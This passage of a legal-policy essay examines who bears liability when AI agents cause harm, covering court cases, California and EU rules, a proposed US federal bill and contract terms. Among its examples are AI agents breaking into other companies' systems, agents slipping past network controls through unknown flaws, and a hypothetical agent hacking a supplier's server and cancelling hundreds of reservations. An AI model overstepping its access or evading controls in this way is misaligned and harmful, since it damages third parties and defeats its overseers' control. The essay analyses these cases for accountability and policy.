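Amazon asked for a rehearing on 18 August, according to FindLaw (2026). MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the appeals court left its ruling in place on 10 September. Amazon then amended its lawsuit. Eslinger's *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (2026) reports that on 1 December the district judge dismissed parts of the lawsuit but allowed the claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed. If the assistant connects to Amazon differently on those devices, the appeals court's August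 reasoning might not protect Perplexity against these claims.

### Careless companies and foreseeable mistakes

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* is the best-known case about an AI system's mistake. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot told him he could claim the discount after travelling, but according to a page on the same website, he couldn't. In 2024 the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which hears small claims, found Air Canada negligent and ordered it to pay him about C$800.

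Moffatt's claim against Air Canada was for negligent misrepresentation, so he had to show that the airline owed him a duty of care, that the information was wrong, that the airline had been careless about its accuracy, and that he reasonably relied on it and lost money. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on it.

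Dickinson Wright expects American courts to reach the same result. That seems likely where a business blames its own chatbot, but the case decides less than people often claim. The tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts, the chatbot gave information but took no action, and the company that supplied the technology wasn't a defendant. Moffatt also had only one business to sue, while Maya would have to choose among several.

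| Party | What it controlled | What it could say about foreseeability |
|---|---|---|
| Model's developer | Training, including practice with web forms | It knew models misread some pages, but had never seen this one |
| Assistant's maker | Spending limits and requests for confirmation | It expected some wrong purchases, but relied on the model to notice extra charges |
| Booking company | The page and the ticked box | It designed the page for people, who could see the box |
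| Studio | Prices and refunds | It didn't know a customer was using an agent |
| Maya | The instruction and access to her card | She asked for a $15 class |

Every statement in the right-hand column could be true, and together they make foreseeability hard to prove, but much depends on how the claimant describes the harm. Courts generally require only that the kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact sequence of events. The assistant's maker could easily have predicted that it would sometimes buy the wrong thing, even though hardly anyone could have predicted that it would leave this box ticked. Maya should therefore describe the harm as an unwanted purchase and point to an easy precaution, such as asking her before spending more than the amount she named.

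Maya would also need evidence, and she has only a card statement. The assistant's maker has the logs, and the developer knows how often the model makes such mistakes. A claimant can usually obtain documents from the other side once a lawsuit is under way, but few people would sue over $900.

Another obstacle is that Maya's loss is purely financial. American courts often reject negligence claims for financial loss alone unless the parties had a special relationship, and product liability normally requires an injury or property damage. She would probably do better to sue the assistant's maker for breach of contract, or the studio under consumer protection law for ticking the box in advance.

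If an agent injures someone, the claimant may not have to prove carelessness under product liability law, but still has to prove a defect. For a design defect, many states require evidence of a reasonable alternative design. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court in Florida allowed product liability claims against a chatbot company to go forward.

A claimant may find it easier to prove a defect when an agent's reasoning and infrastructure are separate. An isolated bad answer doesn't prove that a model is defective, since every model gives some, and few claimants could show how the developer should have trained it differently. A policy check missing from the infrastructure is much easier to explain to a jury, because the claimant can name the check and show that competitors use it and that it would have blocked the action.

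### California's limit on blaming the AI

Since January 2026, a California statute, AB 316, has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Air Canada's argument would therefore fail in California even if a court found it persuasive.

Under AB 316, a claimant still has to prove every element of the claim, and a defendant may still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that something else caused it, or that another party was at fault. In Maya's case, the assistant's maker couldn't argue that the model did it by itself, but it could argue that the booking company's page was misleading. The statute stops companies from shifting responsibility to the software, but it doesn't settle how they should divide that responsibility among themselves.

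AB 316 also wouldn't supply the intent that many hacking laws require. The CFAA and similar state laws generally cover intentional or knowing conduct, and a company may not know that its agent has broken into anything. A pending lawsuit that may test this was brought by the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, which has sued OpenAI over its agents' conduct under California's computer access and unfair competition laws, according to Dickinson Wright. The nonprofit argues that OpenAI can't escape the consequences by claiming that "an AI did it".

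### The AI Agent Accountability Act

A federal bill would deal with the problem of intent directly. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026, after several AI companies had disclosed break-ins by their agents. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes separate tests for the two kinds of company:

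- An operator would be liable under the CFAA if it knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused damage or loss by hacking.
- A developer would be civilly and criminally liable if it knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to implement reasonable safeguards.

The federal attorney general and state attorneys general could also sue to stop either of them.

Suppose an accounting firm tells an agent to find a missing invoice, and the agent breaks into a supplier's server to get it. The firm clearly ran the agent knowingly, so the dispute would be over whether the firm was reckless. The developer could hardly deny having reason to know of the danger after the breaches of 2026, so its case would depend on whether its safeguards were reasonable. Limits that the model can't override would be good evidence that they were.

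The standards need careful drafting. MeriTalk's summary of the operator test describes the agent as acting "recklessly", which is odd because recklessness normally means consciously ignoring a risk. Hawley's own description is clearer, since he wants users to be liable when they deploy agents "in a reckless way", according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. He also describes developers' liability as a matter of reckless design, but "had reason to know" and "reasonable safeguards" sound more like negligence, which is easier to prove. That difference could decide whether an executive goes to prison for a criminal offence.

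*AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported that the senators had introduced the bill. It had not become law by 9 November, when Dickinson Wright published its article. The bill's prospects are uncertain because President Trump has repeatedly rejected further AI regulation. At a Senate hearing the day before the announcement, Hawley's fellow Republicans mostly stayed close to the president's position, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). In the House, Democrat Lori Trahan has proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

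Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the Senate hearing that state tort law is already flexible enough to apply to agents. He agreed that the need to prove intent can limit hacking laws, and he encouraged Congress to make AI developers strictly liable, so that claimants wouldn't have to prove fault. Under strict liability, claimants like Maya wouldn't have to argue about foreseeability. But a developer could also have to pay when a customer had removed sensible limits, unless the law let the developer recover the money from that customer.

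### European duties and European compensation

The European Union separates rules about how companies must behave from rules about compensation. Its AI Act places duties on the deployer and on the *provider*, which develops an AI system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name.

Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system, such as software that screens job applicants, must manage risks, document the system, and design it to keep logs and allow human oversight. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to competent people, monitor the system, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Most of these duties will apply only from December 2027 or later. Regulators can fine a company that breaks them, but the Act doesn't itself give an injured person a right to compensation.

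The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and an injured person doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. If a defective component caused the harm, its manufacturer can be liable along with the manufacturer of the whole product, so both the agent's maker and the model's developer could have to pay. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control can also count as a manufacturer. The directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to put it into national law.

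The directive also lets a court order the defendant to disclose documents once the claimant has made a plausible case. If technical complexity makes a defect or its effect excessively difficult to prove, the court can presume either one, provided the claimant shows that it is likely. The defendant can try to rebut the presumption. These rules would help someone injured by an agent whose logs belong to several companies.

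Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury, damage to property, or loss of data that they don't use professionally. A company like PocketOS couldn't claim for its lost customer database, and Maya couldn't use the directive to recover $900. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made some fault-based claims easier to prove, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025, when agreement seemed unlikely. Businesses and people with purely financial losses therefore depend mainly on their contracts and on each country's own law of fault.

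### Contracts that pass the loss to the customer

Companies can change much of this allocation between themselves. Dickinson Wright reports that one of the largest AI companies, which it doesn't name, updated its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. The firm points out that lawmakers are trying to place more liability on the companies that build agents, while this supplier is using its contract to move liability to customers.

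Three kinds of contract clause can shift a loss from the supplier to the customer. In a disclaimer, the supplier states that it doesn't promise accurate results. A cap limits what the supplier must pay if it breaks the contract. An indemnity requires the customer to reimburse the supplier when a third party sues the supplier.

Suppose a hotel chain pays $2,000 a month for a booking agent, under a contract that caps the supplier's liability at one year's fees. The agent cancels hundreds of reservations and costs the chain $500,000. Even if the chain proves that the supplier broke the contract, it recovers at most $24,000. The guests never agreed to the cap, so they might still be able to sue the supplier in tort. But if the contract contains a broad indemnity, the supplier can make the hotel chain pay for those claims.

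Customers can reasonably be asked to bear some of this risk, because the supplier can't see every system the chain connects and didn't choose to let the agent cancel reservations without approval. That doesn't justify making the chain responsible for everything, since the chain can't inspect the model's training or repair a fault in the supplier's harness. A fairer contract would make the supplier pay for losses from defects in the parts it controls, and the customer pay for losses from the permissions it grants. A large hotel group may be able to negotiate such terms, but a small business usually has to accept the standard ones or go elsewhere.

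The law also limits what these clauses can do. Courts in many places refuse to enforce some terms that are grossly unfair or that excuse serious misconduct, although they give businesses less protection than consumers. Under the EU directive, a manufacturer can't use a contract to exclude or limit its liability to an injured person. The supplier also bears the loss if a customer that promised an indemnity has no money to pay it.

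### Regulating permissions instead of decisions

Osmond and Jego (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, argue that much existing AI regulation has the wrong target. They examine how eleven laws, policies and other documents describe agents, and find four recurring mistakes: describing software in human terms, confusing agents with groups of agents, treating autonomy as a matter of degree, and claiming that agents learn while they work. The European Data Protection Supervisor, for example, reserves "agentic AI" for a system that coordinates several agents, although a single model with tools can do just as much damage.

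Osmond and Jego argue that a model becomes an agent when ordinary code runs it in a loop and carries out its commands. By this definition, a large model can't act at all without tools, and even a small model is highly agentic if it can write to a database. They conclude that rules should address the system prompt, permissions, interfaces, sandbox and loop. If an agent reads personal data it doesn't need, a regulator should ask who failed to restrict its access rather than why the system "decided" to look.

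This is good advice for anyone writing technical requirements. An inspector can check whether an agent's token allows it to delete a database, but nobody can yet reliably check whether its judgement is sound. The advice also directs attention to people who made specific choices, much as Hilbert's layers do.

But the prompt, permissions and orchestration code limit what an agent does less strictly than Osmond and Jego claim. A model can ignore its prompt, and OpenAI's agents got past network controls in July 2026 by exploiting flaws that their developer didn't know about. Permissions also leave room for different behavior. If two models have identical access to a company's email account, one might send insults to customers while the other doesn't. A regulator that inspected only the code around the models would miss that difference.

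Autonomy can also be a matter of degree, even if the loop is not. An agent that must ask before spending $100 and one that can spend $1 million without asking may run the same code, but a regulator has good reason to treat them differently. Osmond and Jego's own proposed definition requires "minimal human intervention", which is a matter of degree, and refers to an agent "planning" and "adapting its behaviour".

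One criticism of the EU AI Act is that its division between provider and deployer doesn't suit agents. For example, a company might take a freely available model, put it in a loop and give it write access to a customer database. The company has then transformed what the system can do, and critics say the Act offers no clear way to assign liability for the result. The difficulty is real, but the Act does distinguish the provider of a general-purpose model from the provider of a system built on it. A company that builds such a system and puts it into service under its own name can be a provider itself. A deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system can also take on the provider's duties.

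Osmond and Jego's survey is also incomplete. For Singapore, it uses the government's 2020 general AI framework, although the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority had published a framework specifically for agents in January 2026. The newer framework recommends limiting an agent's access to tools and systems, which is close to what Osmond and Jego want.

Detailed technical rules can also become outdated, because designs change faster than statutes. A law requiring particular controls on system prompts could become useless if developers stopped using system prompts, and a company could comply with every required control while ignoring an obvious danger that none of them addressed. Ohm's point about the flexibility of tort law applies here, although he wasn't responding to Osmond and Jego. A general duty to take reasonable care can cover a design that nobody had imagined when the law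 was written.

A statute could require reasonable safeguards, as the Hawley–Murphy bill would, while technical standards set out what those usually include for agents that handle payments or customer data. A company that gave its agent an unrestricted token would then have to explain why it had departed from the standard, however the statute described the agent.
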